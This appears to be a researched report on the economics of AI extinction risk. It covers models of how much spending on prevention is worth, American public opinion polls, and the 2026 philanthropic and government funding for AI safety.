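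With the full cost included, the risk has to exceed about 2.4 per cent before any spending is worthwhile for a selfish person. AI researchers' median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction or a similar outcome would be well above that if the danger lay within the decade, but their survey question set no such date. In a rough recalculation over Jones's ranges, spending nothing would be best in about 85 per cent of the simulation runs, up from 33 per cent before the correction.

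The quick estimate remains above zero. Dividing 1.8 per cent by ten gives 0.18 per cent of GDP, or about $50 billion a year for the United States. The difference comes from what each method assumes about the first dollars spent. The quick estimate assumes that a 1 per cent rise in spending always lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent, so each doubling of the budget lowers a 1 per cent risk by about 0.007 percentage points. A doubling costs little while the budget is small, so the first dollars achieve the most. In the main model, the first billion dollars achieve hardly more than the thousandth billion.

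### How well money reduces the risk

The two American calculations differ sharply on how much spending would reduce risk. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, about twenty times as much. Part of the difference is that their package includes measures against pandemics, and there are many such measures the government could buy. Much of the spending on AI would go to research that might not succeed.

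Jones's assumption looks too pessimistic for small budgets. It concerns the effect of spending an entire year's GDP, $29 trillion, and few research fields could use that much well. The first few billion dollars could fund the most promising projects and the best-qualified researchers, so each of those dollars should achieve far more than the average dollar of the full sum. But more money might achieve almost nothing if the main obstacle is that companies are racing each other, or that nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system safe. Jones ends his slides by asking which strategies are effective.

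Those slides call $100 billion a year, a third of 1 per cent of GDP, straightforward to justify. Over ten years that would cost $1 trillion. Jones's figures, adjusted for ageing and discounting, value a life lost ten years from now at about $6.8 million, so lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth about $230 billion to living Americans. To justify its cost, the programme would need to lower the risk by about 0.043 points, or a little over 4 per cent of a 1 per cent risk. Jones's baseline predicts a cut of only 0.012 points. At the rate Shulman and Thornley assume, $1 trillion would buy a cut of 0.25 points, nearly six times the cut needed.

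A smaller US programme of $10 billion a year for a decade would benefit living Americans on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 0.0043 percentage points, or one in 23,000. It would be odd to be sure that $100 billion of well-chosen work could not achieve this. The self-interested case for spending some tens of billions of dollars a year therefore seems fairly strong. Spending several per cent of GDP would be justified only if the risk were well above 1 per cent or there were unusually effective ways to spend the money.

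### Dangers further away

Jones reports optimal annual spending of 16.9 per cent of GDP if the danger is 5 years off, 15.8 per cent at 10 years and 10.2 per cent at 20. These figures understate how much a delay weakens the selfish case, because a longer wait also gives people more years to pay. Total spending rises from about 0.8 years of GDP for a 5-year wait to 2.0 for a 20-year wait. The return on the first dollar shows the effect of delay more clearly. The table below extends his calculation to 30 and 40 years.

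| Years until the danger | Share of GDP a year, Jones's method | Return on the first dollar, all years charged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% | 52 cents |
| 10 | 15.8% | 42 cents |
| 20 | 10.2% | 26 cents |
| 30 | 5.4% | 12 cents |
| 40 | 0% | 0 cents |

The return falls because Jones's typical American is 40 years old and has 40 years left to live. If the danger is ten years away, a catastrophe would take 30 years of life from this person, so Jones lowers the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million. If the danger is 40 years away, the person would have no years left to lose and so has no selfish reason to pay.

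Real populations include children, so the decline is slower. About 60 per cent of the people alive in 2026 should still be alive 40 years later, with some 23 years left on average. Together they would have roughly a third of the life-years that people alive today have left. If this third replaces Jones's zero, the first dollar spent returns about 13 cents for a danger 40 years away, compared with 42 cents for one 10 years away. Moving the danger from 40 years away to 10 therefore makes the selfish case about three times as strong. But an effective enough measure would have been worth buying for selfish reasons even when AI seemed 40 years off.

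### What future generations and foreigners add

If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, Jones calculates that optimal spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. He values each future life at twice that of a 40-year-old, because a newborn has about twice as long to live.

Ten years from now, living people would have the equivalent of 135 years of consumption left to lose, and the future generation would add another 360. Including that generation makes the total nearly four times as large, but spending less than doubles, because each extra dollar achieves less as the budget grows and people mind each further sacrifice more. This suggests that once living people have a strong enough reason to act, ignoring future people reduces safety by less than a simple count of lives would imply.

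Correcting the cost so that people pay for all ten years complicates that conclusion. Optimal spending is then zero if only the living count, but 4.9 per cent of GDP if the future generation counts too. Including future people matters most when the interests of the living fall just short of justifying any spending, as they do at a 1 per cent risk on Jones's estimate of how effectively spending reduces risk. At a 5 per cent risk, or with more effective measures, the interests of the living alone would justify a large programme.

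Even by Jones's original method, a selfish person would spend nothing on a danger 40 years away, but someone who cared about one future generation would spend about 12 per cent of GDP a year. The intergenerational explanation of neglect predicts this pattern for distant dangers.

Concern for living foreigners also raises optimal spending, without any appeal to future generations. An extension of Jones's model estimates this concern from what governments already spend on life-saving foreign aid, and raises the quick estimate from 1.8 per cent of GDP to about 4 per cent. The increase is large because preventing extinction protects some eight billion people at once, so even the slight concern for strangers implied by aid budgets adds up. The 4 per cent needs the same correction as the 1.8 per cent, which would reduce it to about 0.4 per cent a year over ten years.

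### Whether extinction is worth the sum of the lives lost

All these calculations value the end of humanity by adding up the lives of the people it would kill. Chevalier doubts that societies' choices support this method. She looked at spending on asteroid defence, which resembles AI safety in that an impact could kill everyone and no country can keep the protection to itself.

She estimates that the chance of an asteroid destroying the United States or a substantial part of it was 2.4 in a million per year before the American programme began in earnest in 2015. She guesses that the programme, which successfully tested deflecting an asteroid in 2022, has halved this chance. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 of 340 million Americans in expectation. At a generous total cost of $3 billion, the government paid around $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses. The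 cost per life could be even lower, because she counts only ten years of a lasting benefit. It would be higher if the last dollars achieved less than the first.

Chevalier considers whether people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Low spending is only weak evidence that they do, because governments may not spend what their citizens would want. She cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which only 9 per cent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She also suggests that the public finds tiny probabilities hard to judge and that countries leave each other to pay. Either would keep spending below what people's own interests justify, however much they value survival. She accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI.

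Her comparison does show a limit of American figures. Estimates of the value of a statistical life are about half as high in Europe, where incomes are lower, and would be lower still in poor countries. Most of the people AI might kill live outside the United States and could pay much less per head for the same protection.

### What removing the whole risk would be worth

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimated how much consumption a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity would give up to eliminate the risk. Their estimates are the highest of all. In their central case, AI makes the economy grow by 30 per cent a year and the planner discounts the future at 3 per cent. The planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. Even when the chance of immediate extinction is 1 per cent,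 with a further 1 per cent chance of extinction after 50 years, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent under every combination of growth and discounting they tried.

For immediate extinction, their result follows from a short formula. The share of consumption worth giving up is

*1 − exp[−p × (ln C + g/ρ)]*

where *p* is the chance of extinction, *C* is today's consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive, *g* is the growth rate and *ρ* is the discount rate. The term *g/ρ* is 10 in the central case, so much of what the planner is protecting is the enormous wealth that safe AI would bring.

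Two features raise the estimate of justified spending. The published numbers correspond to a *C* of about 47,000, as if a person could survive on about a dollar a year. The planner also counts people in all future centuries, so the calculation isn't limited to the interests of people alive today.

If today's consumption is a hundred times the survival level, and we count only a person with 40 years left to live, that person would give up 61 per cent of consumption each year to remove a 10 per cent risk, and 9 per cent to remove a 1 per cent risk. If growth stays at an ordinary 1.75 per cent, the 9 per cent falls to just under 5 per cent. This is close to the estimate based on the value of a statistical life, by which removing a 1 per cent risk is worth 1.8 years of consumption, or 4.5 per cent a year over 40 years.

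These percentages are what eliminating the risk entirely would be worth, so they are an upper limit on sensible spending. Growiec and Prettner do not estimate how much spending would reduce the risk. Their conclusion that the world underinvests colossally therefore also depends on the assumption that some available measures would reduce the risk enough to justify their cost.

The assumed survival level matters even more for another of their results. They find that if extra wealth brings sharply diminishing satisfaction, the planner should refuse to develop transformative AI unless the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 per cent. The limit is this low because, at their original setting, people today already have more than 99 per cent of the satisfaction that wealth could ever give them, and so have almost nothing to gain from AI. If consumption is instead set at a hundred times the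 survival level, the limit rises to about 6 per cent.

### Whether a higher risk makes people less willing to pay

All the calculations so far imply that people should spend more on prevention as the danger grows. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that believing extinction is more likely may instead reduce the incentive to prevent it. Prevention requires people to give up consumption now for a future benefit, and those who doubt they will live to enjoy that benefit prefer to consume now.

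In their model, a selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by *(1 − M)(1 − m)*, where *M* is the yearly risk of human extinction and *m* is the person's yearly risk of dying from other causes. The two risks have the same effect on this person. For a parent who cares about their descendants as much as about themselves, *m* matters less because their children will live on after them. In a family of constant size, *m* has no effect and only *M* matters. Having children doesn't protect against extinction, so learning of a threat to humanity would make such a parent more impatient than learning of an equal threat to their own life.

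The effect is small at the level of risk in Jones's baseline. A 1 per cent chance of extinction per decade is about 0.1 per cent a year, which reduces the value of a benefit 20 years away by only 2 per cent. People's existing impatience matters far more. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33 per cent a year on average. At that rate, a benefit ten years away is worth only 6 per cent of what it would be worth today, and hardly any of the spending in this section would appeal to the people it protects. Economists who model whole economies use rates closer to 5 per cent, which fit how much people save and invest.

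A greater danger does reduce the incentive for some kinds of spending. If the risk is 20 per cent per decade and stays there, a benefit 20 years away loses 36 per cent of its value. This weakens the case for slow investments that don't reduce the risk of extinction, such as a new railway. It also weakens the case for a safety measure that removes a small, fixed amount of risk, because the people it saves may soon die from the remaining danger.

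A higher risk does not usually weaken the case for measures that remove a given share of it. Halving a risk of 20 per cent saves twenty times as many lives as halving a risk of 1 per cent. If the 20 per cent risk recurred every decade, a person with 40 years left would expect to live about a third fewer of them, but the gain from halving the risk once would still be about thirteen times the gain from halving a 1 per cent risk. Growiec and Prettner's model does not include this gain, because it treats the risk of extinction as fixed and derives only how people discount the future.

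The paper's discussion allows that people who believed a measure would lower the risk could support it and also become more hopeful about the future it protects. Its examples are certain lines of safety research and a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities. The paradox therefore applies mainly to people who think the danger is great and prevention is hopeless, and who might reasonably prefer to spend the money on something they can enjoy now.

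## How much concern there is and how much is spent

Most Americans worry that AI could threaten human survival, but few rank AI among the issues that matter most to their vote. Grants and government budgets for reducing the danger should total about $2 billion worldwide in 2026. Grants have more than tripled in a year, yet companies are investing about 500 times as much in AI itself. The danger to living Americans alone would probably justify spending tens of billions of dollars a year on reducing it.

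### Worry about extinction

In late September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). When YouGov asked 20,810 adults in 2023 about the possibility that AI would end the human race, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned.

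The rise from 46 to 73 per cent probably overstates the change. A potential threat to survival is easier to worry about than the end of the human race, and Quinnipiac ran its poll soon after public warnings about rogue AI agents. YouGov's own comparison, in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, is better evidence. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 per cent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026. AI advanced equally fast for liberals and conservatives, so shorter timelines are unlikely to fully explain why only liberals became more worried.

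Far fewer people expect extinction than worry about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken in late May and early June, in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's 73 per cent, because someone who accepted AI researchers' median estimate of 5 per cent would have good reason to be very concerned and would still call extinction unlikely.

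People also fear other things about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and 52 per cent felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021.

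If people were responding to their own risk of death, shorter timelines should have changed the views of those over 50 the most, but Pew's results don't fit this. From 2023 to 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30, fell from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64, and hardly changed among those over 65. Gallup (2026) also found that young adults had become less positive about AI than other age groups had, partly because of jobs. Neither pollster asked about extinction here, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that people respond to their own risk. But growing worry about AI in general can't be taken as a response to a nearer catastrophe.

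All these respondents live in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the people whom a global catastrophe would threaten.

### How AI ranks among voters' priorities

The share of voters who name AI as an important issue depends heavily on how many issues they can name. In October 2026, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 1,119 adults, who could name several issues as among the most important to their vote. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 85 per cent named the economy, 69 per cent health care, 64 per cent the war with Iran and 35 per cent AI.

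In the poll Jain reported, voters could list only two issues, and 6 per cent listed AI. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that on election day in November, about four in ten voters chose the economy as the single most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. That left roughly three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

Jain's numbers also show how little expecting extinction affects voters' priorities. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, so only about 2 per cent both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. About one in fourteen of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about one in eighteen of all other voters. Rounding makes both fractions uncertain, but they look similar.

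The finding that would most damage the argument from short timelines is that people who think AI may well kill them want no more done about it than anyone else. This result comes close, but Jain doesn't say when these voters expect extinction, and someone who expects it in 2150 can sensibly put the price of groceries first. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI affecting their lives. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would change this.

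Politicians probably know that AI is not a priority for most voters. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters. Inflation and the cost of living got 93 per cent, and AI and data centres together got 6 per cent. Voters who do care about AI also have no obvious party to support. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent thought neither party would do a good job.

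Data centres are the exception. EconoTimes reports that 30 per cent of registered voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote, and that 72 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". But people can oppose a nearby data centre without having any view on human extinction, so these numbers don't measure demand for safety.

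People can rank a risk low and still think it important to address. Hardly anyone votes for a member of Congress based on asteroid policy, but in the 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, only about one in ten Americans thought that monitoring asteroids that could hit Earth was not too important for NASA or should not be done.

### What people would give up

Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down. Thirty per cent said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent said they should slow down. Labow reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly.

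Slowing AI down is a sacrifice only for people who expect to gain from it. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. They would benefit from a slowdown even if there were no risk of extinction, so their support for safety standards is weak evidence of how much they would give up to reduce that risk.

None of these questions mentions money. To measure willingness to pay, a pollster would have to specify a sum, who would pay it, and how much the risk would fall. The sums could be ordinary. The main federal office for testing advanced AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. Raising that to $100 million would cost each American about 26 cents a year. A $10 billion programme would cost about $30 per person, and a $100 billion programme about $300.

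Most people might well agree to pay 26 cents and refuse to pay $300, but their general support for safety doesn't show the most they would pay. Even a well-designed survey would leave some doubt, because people often say they would pay similar amounts for large and small reductions in a tiny risk.

### What philanthropists and governments spend

Most of the traceable money comes from philanthropists. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists thirteen funders, of which Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from the married couple Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and it reports its own totals in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

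Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) give the latest figures for the British and American governments. The table is in millions of dollars, and dashes mark missing figures, not zeros.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | What the 2026 figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 | Commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field; some cover several years |
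| OpenAI Foundation | – | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate; includes defences against biological and cyber threats |
| Longview Philanthropy | about 30 | over 60 | 200 | A target that it has since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | – | 30 | up to 100 | A ceiling for all its causes, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | 100 | A plan; it had raised over 60 by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 41 | 35 | 64 | Grants from its main round, mostly for AI |
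| Seven smaller funders | – | 32 | 138 | Payments so far and forecasts |
| UK AI Security Institute | – | – | 161 | An extra £120 million on top of its existing budget |
| US CAISI | – | – | up to 10 | Money from Congress for fiscal year 2026 |

The grants add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026. The same funders gave $510 million to $570 million in 2025, depending on which figure one uses for Coefficient. The two government entries bring the 2026 total to about $2 billion.

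Some of the 2026 money may not arrive. By 1 November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants, although in June it was finalising more than $130 million. Total grants would still be about $1.5 billion if the Foundation gave only that much, Longview gave no more than last year, Astralis stopped at $60 million and Macroscopic gave half its ceiling.

The total also counts some money twice. Moskovitz, for example, is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, and Coefficient supports some of the smaller funders. Manifund thinks these overlaps make little difference. A bigger problem is that money committed in 2026 can pay for work in 2028. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant,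 $160 million, is for Resolution, a new research organisation that is unlikely to spend it all at once.

The British money, £120 million, went to an institute that tests the most powerful AI models before companies release them. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the funding followed security incidents during testing that involved OpenAI and Anthropic models. It is part of a package of about £600 million. Reuters lists another £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence. Most of the rest supports British industry, through items such as a robotics fund and a chip design academy. A reasonable total for Britain's new spending on AI risk is therefore £120 million, or £415 million if biosecurity and cyber defence are included. The headline figure of £600 million is too high because it also counts the support for industry.

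Congress has been slower. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously backed a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The centre's 2026 funding is about 3 cents per American, while the British institute's extra funding alone is about £1.70 per UK resident.

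### What companies spend

AI companies employ their own safety researchers, and these teams could easily cost more than all the grants combined. Reuters puts Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 at more than $12 billion. If Anthropic spent 5 per cent of that on safety, to take an illustrative figure, that would be over $600 million, more than all the traced grants that year combined. The true share depends partly on what counts as safety. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon lowers the risk of catastrophe, but the company would need to do some of that work anyway to sell the product.

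Companies also give money and services to outsiders. According to Manifund's list, the chip maker Nvidia has committed computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, an AI training-data company, has promised $5 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started a safety fund of more than $10 million in 2023, which now seems to be winding down. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the British biosecurity programme with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits cost a company less than their face value, because supplying a little more computing costs less than the list price.

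### Why published totals differ

Published spending totals range from a few hundred million dollars a year worldwide to between $1 billion and $2 billion for the United States alone. US spending can't exceed world spending, so the estimates must include different things or cover different years.

Totals for even one funder in one year vary widely depending on what is counted. For 2025, Coefficient's main AI fund lists $324 million in grants. Coefficient reports committing $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building. Manifund also counts a second fund, for global catastrophic risks, and gets $409 million. Coefficient gave over $1 billion to all causes, including global health. Manifund warns that the public database omits some large grants, so even the $324 million figure may be too low.

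Choices about which spending to count can produce both ends of the published range. In 2024, grants from Coefficient, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund came to about $240 million, so a worldwide total based on grants for that year would be a few hundred million dollars. Because most of the leading AI companies are American, a United States estimate that included their safety teams, federal research and work on cyber security could pass $1 billion without any increase in grants. The $2 billion total for 2026 leaves out companies' internal spending, so it is a low estimate of all mitigation spending.

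### What would count as proportionate

Investment in AI is the most common comparison. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts the American share at $581 billion. The bank started from the planned capital spending of the big American cloud companies and subtracted what they spent in 2022, before the AI boom. It then added spending by private companies and firms outside the United States. Two cross-checks, one using company profits and the other official and trade data, gave similar results.

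On these numbers, $2 billion for safety is 20 cents for every $100 of investment. This ratio is a sensible measure if you think the people creating a danger should pay to control it. But much of the investment goes to chips and buildings, whose prices don't depend on how dangerous AI is. If a stock market crash halved investment, the ratio would double even if nobody did any more safety work.

Goldman Sachs puts AI investment at 0.9 per cent of world GDP, which implies that mitigation spending is about 0.002 per cent of GDP, or 24 cents for each person alive. This comparison shows that humanity could clearly afford to spend more, but not whether spending more would help.

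Spending on other causes of death takes the size of the danger into account. Nearly 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, and the 2021 infrastructure law gave the main federal road safety fund roughly $3 billion a year, or about $75,000 per death. Jones's baseline for AI is a 1 per cent chance of extinction over ten years, which is equivalent to an average of 340,000 expected American deaths a year. CAISI's budget is about $30 per expected American death. The whole $2 billion is about $240 per expected death worldwide.

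These figures depend on the assumed 1 per cent chance of extinction. AI safety would receive as much per expected death as American roads do if that chance were about one in 30,000 per decade. Almost everyone who takes the danger seriously puts it well above that, so by this measure AI safety gets far too little. However, engineers know that crash barriers and better junctions save lives, while much of the AI safety money goes to research that may fail.

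Economists would therefore ask what the next dollar achieves, and the evidence on that is mixed. Some good projects do seem to go without money. Grantmaking.ai, a new programme run under Manifund, received 581 applications for its first $1 million and funded 33 of them. Coefficient, however, says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its own growth. But new researchers take years to train, so a shortage of people now is partly a result of low spending earlier.

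### Whether concern has moved money

Spending has grown so fast that concern about AI must have had some effect on it. Coefficient's commitments roughly doubled in 2025 and will almost triple in 2026, to about six times their 2024 level. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The growth in grants could reflect a larger AI industry. Goldman Sachs estimates that companies will have invested $1.8 trillion in AI since 2022 by the end of 2026, which leaves about $800 billion for the three years before 2026. If half of that came in 2025, investment has grown about 2.5 times in a year, while grants have grown at least 3.3 times. On that assumption, grants have risen from about 13 cents per $100 of investment to 19 cents, or to 15 cents using the more cautious total. Safety's share seems to be rising slightly from a very low level. Goldman Sachs expects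 AI investment to reach 1.3 per cent of world GDP in 2027, so safety spending will have to grow by about half to keep its share.

Shorter timelines partly explain this growth. Coefficient's head of grantmaking for AI safety and biosecurity writes that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years, and that his own timelines have shortened too. He also wants the field to be ready for a possible wave of new donors, and thinks most of the work would be worth funding even if timelines were long.

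This is the direction the argument from short timelines predicts, but the people paying are unusual. More than half of the grants expected in 2026 come from Coefficient, and therefore mostly from one couple. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes its purpose as the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. Donors who already cared about the distant future had reasons to pay before the danger came close, and shorter timelines may only have made them hurry. We can't infer from their giving what ordinary people would do out of fear for their own lives. In the United States, the part of the total that voters control most directly is still CAISI's $10 million.

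Voters may also be asking for something that safety budgets don't measure. According to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted the government to write new regulations for AI. Regulation costs the government little, but it can cost companies and their customers a great deal. If compulsory safety tests delayed the use of $1 trillion worth of new equipment by one month, and investors needed a return of 10 per cent a year, the delay would cost them about $8 billion, four times all the spending in the table.

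A government could therefore make large sacrifices for safety while its safety institute stayed small. It could also pass rules that require companies to do only what they already do, which would cost nothing and probably achieve little. A draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would establish CAISI in law and add safety provisions for the most advanced models. It would also override many state AI laws, so American companies might spend less on safety than they do now.

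## Whether a nearer date changes what people believe and demand

The argument from short timelines depends on people whom AI might kill asking for protection. They first have to hear that AI may arrive soon, believe it, and worry about what it will do. Then they have to want the government to step in, and want it enough to sign something, change their vote or pay. A nearer date seems to move people only a little way through these steps. The number of people falls most between holding an opinion and acting on it.

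### An experiment with three dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether an earlier date changes opinions. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to threaten jobs in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no forecast.

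Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including limits on automation, retraining, a universal basic income and more money for AI research.

According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally didn't make people more worried about job loss or more supportive of any of the policies it lists. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about losing jobs to technology than among people who had read none, but no difference in the policies people wanted. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

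This goes against construal level theory, a psychological theory which Menon and Zhang drew on. According to the theory, people think about distant events abstractly and near ones in concrete detail. Someone who has booked a holiday for next year thinks about rest and sunshine, but the night before leaving they think about passports and the bus to the airport. A forecast of job loss in 2026 should likewise make people think of next month's rent, and so worry them more than a forecast for 2060.

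Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible. If so, an earlier date makes a danger more frightening to those who believe it but also easier to doubt. The doubters had a point about 2026, since the year is nearly over and schools still employ teachers. Failed forecasts like this probably make the next early date harder to believe.

The odd result for 2060 shouldn't carry much weight, though. If the four groups were about equal, each had some 610 people, and support for a policy would have to differ by nearly 6 percentage points between two groups for the difference to be statistically significant. Menon and Zhang could easily have missed a real change of 3 points. The fact that only one of the two effects was significant also doesn't mean that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did. The experiment does show that moving the date by 34 years made no dramatic difference.

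It is less clear what an experiment about jobs can show about catastrophe. Retraining and a basic income help people after they lose their jobs, so someone who fully believed the 2026 forecast could sensibly wait before asking for either. People would have to ask for safety measures against extinction beforehand. But limits on automation would also have to come before the job losses, and support for those didn't rise either.

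Death is also much worse than unemployment, so people who are unmoved by the threat of losing jobs might still react to the threat of extinction. But nearly everyone knows somebody who has lost a job, which should make unemployment feel like the more real danger. The experiment therefore makes it somewhat less likely that an early date for extinction would change many people's policy views. A better test would attach the same three years to a forecast of extinction.

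### What people already expect

Surveys of Americans only partly support the explanation that most people don't believe advanced AI will arrive soon, because many respondents have expected it soon for years. In the survey behind GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a January 2019 report, respondents gave even odds that such intelligence would exist by 2026. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey on artificial intelligence, morality and sentience (AIMS), the median American expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. Metaculus forecasters at the time expected AGI in nine years.

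The institute didn't define these terms, so some respondents may have imagined little more than a better chatbot. But many people seem to give early dates even when the terms are defined. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, defined "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI before asking 2,000 American adults about them. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 49 per cent expected expert-level AI within two years and 49 per cent expected superhuman AI within five. The polling company Public First found that 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, almost the same share as a year earlier.

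However, Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports a YouGov survey in which 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. YouGov ran that survey in late October 2025, within a month of the Future of Life Institute's. The 61 per cent and the 49 per cent who expected superhuman AI within five years add up to 110 per cent, so if both samples represent the same public, at least about one American in ten would give both answers. Many people probably have no settled view about when superhuman AI will arrive and make up an answer when a pollster asks.

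The clearest evidence of disbelief comes from a survey of 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024, reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025). Respondents first said whether each development would happen at all, and only those who said yes were asked for a date. Seventy-two per cent said that AI would never do all jobs as well as humans, and 66 per cent that it would never lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. Only a quarter of the people invited took part, and asking about "all types of jobs" invites scepticism, as it does among AI researchers.

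Most of the Swedes who expected these things expected them within 20 years, including about 80 per cent of those who thought AI would do all jobs and about two-thirds of those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence. Only 5 per cent of all respondents thought AI would take more than 20 years to do all jobs. The typical disagreement in Sweden was therefore between never and within a couple of decades, whereas longer timelines were common among experts.

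On more precise questions, the public appears to expect slower progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute also put its spring 2026 questions to members of the public. Their median date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had raised their rating of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.39 levels on the institute's ten-level scale, experts by 0.20 and the public by only 0.07. In March 2026, a slight majority told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected, but that seems to have had little effect on what people expect next.

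Disbelief probably explains some of the weak demand for protection, and perhaps much of it in Sweden. It can't explain all of it in the United States, where about half of people say superhuman AI will exist within five years but only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their top two issues.

The surveys also make the argument from short timelines harder to test on the general public. If Americans already expected high-level machine intelligence by 2026 when GovAI surveyed them, they did not have long timelines that later forecasts could shorten. The fall in forecast dates since 2020 was new information mainly for people who follow forecasters.

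### Whether danger that feels closer changes policy views

Climate campaigners faced a similar problem, and many tried to show people that warming would affect their own town in their own lifetime. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012), in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, found that British adults who saw climate change as closer were generally more concerned about it. But people who expected serious effects on developing countries were also more willing to act, even though that harm was far away. A survey like this can't show that seeing climate change as close causes concern, because people who are already worried may come to see the danger as close.

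Experiments are better at separating cause from effect, and their results have disappointed campaigners. According to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's article, their findings fit a larger literature in which making people feel closer to a risk does not necessarily increase their support for policies against it.

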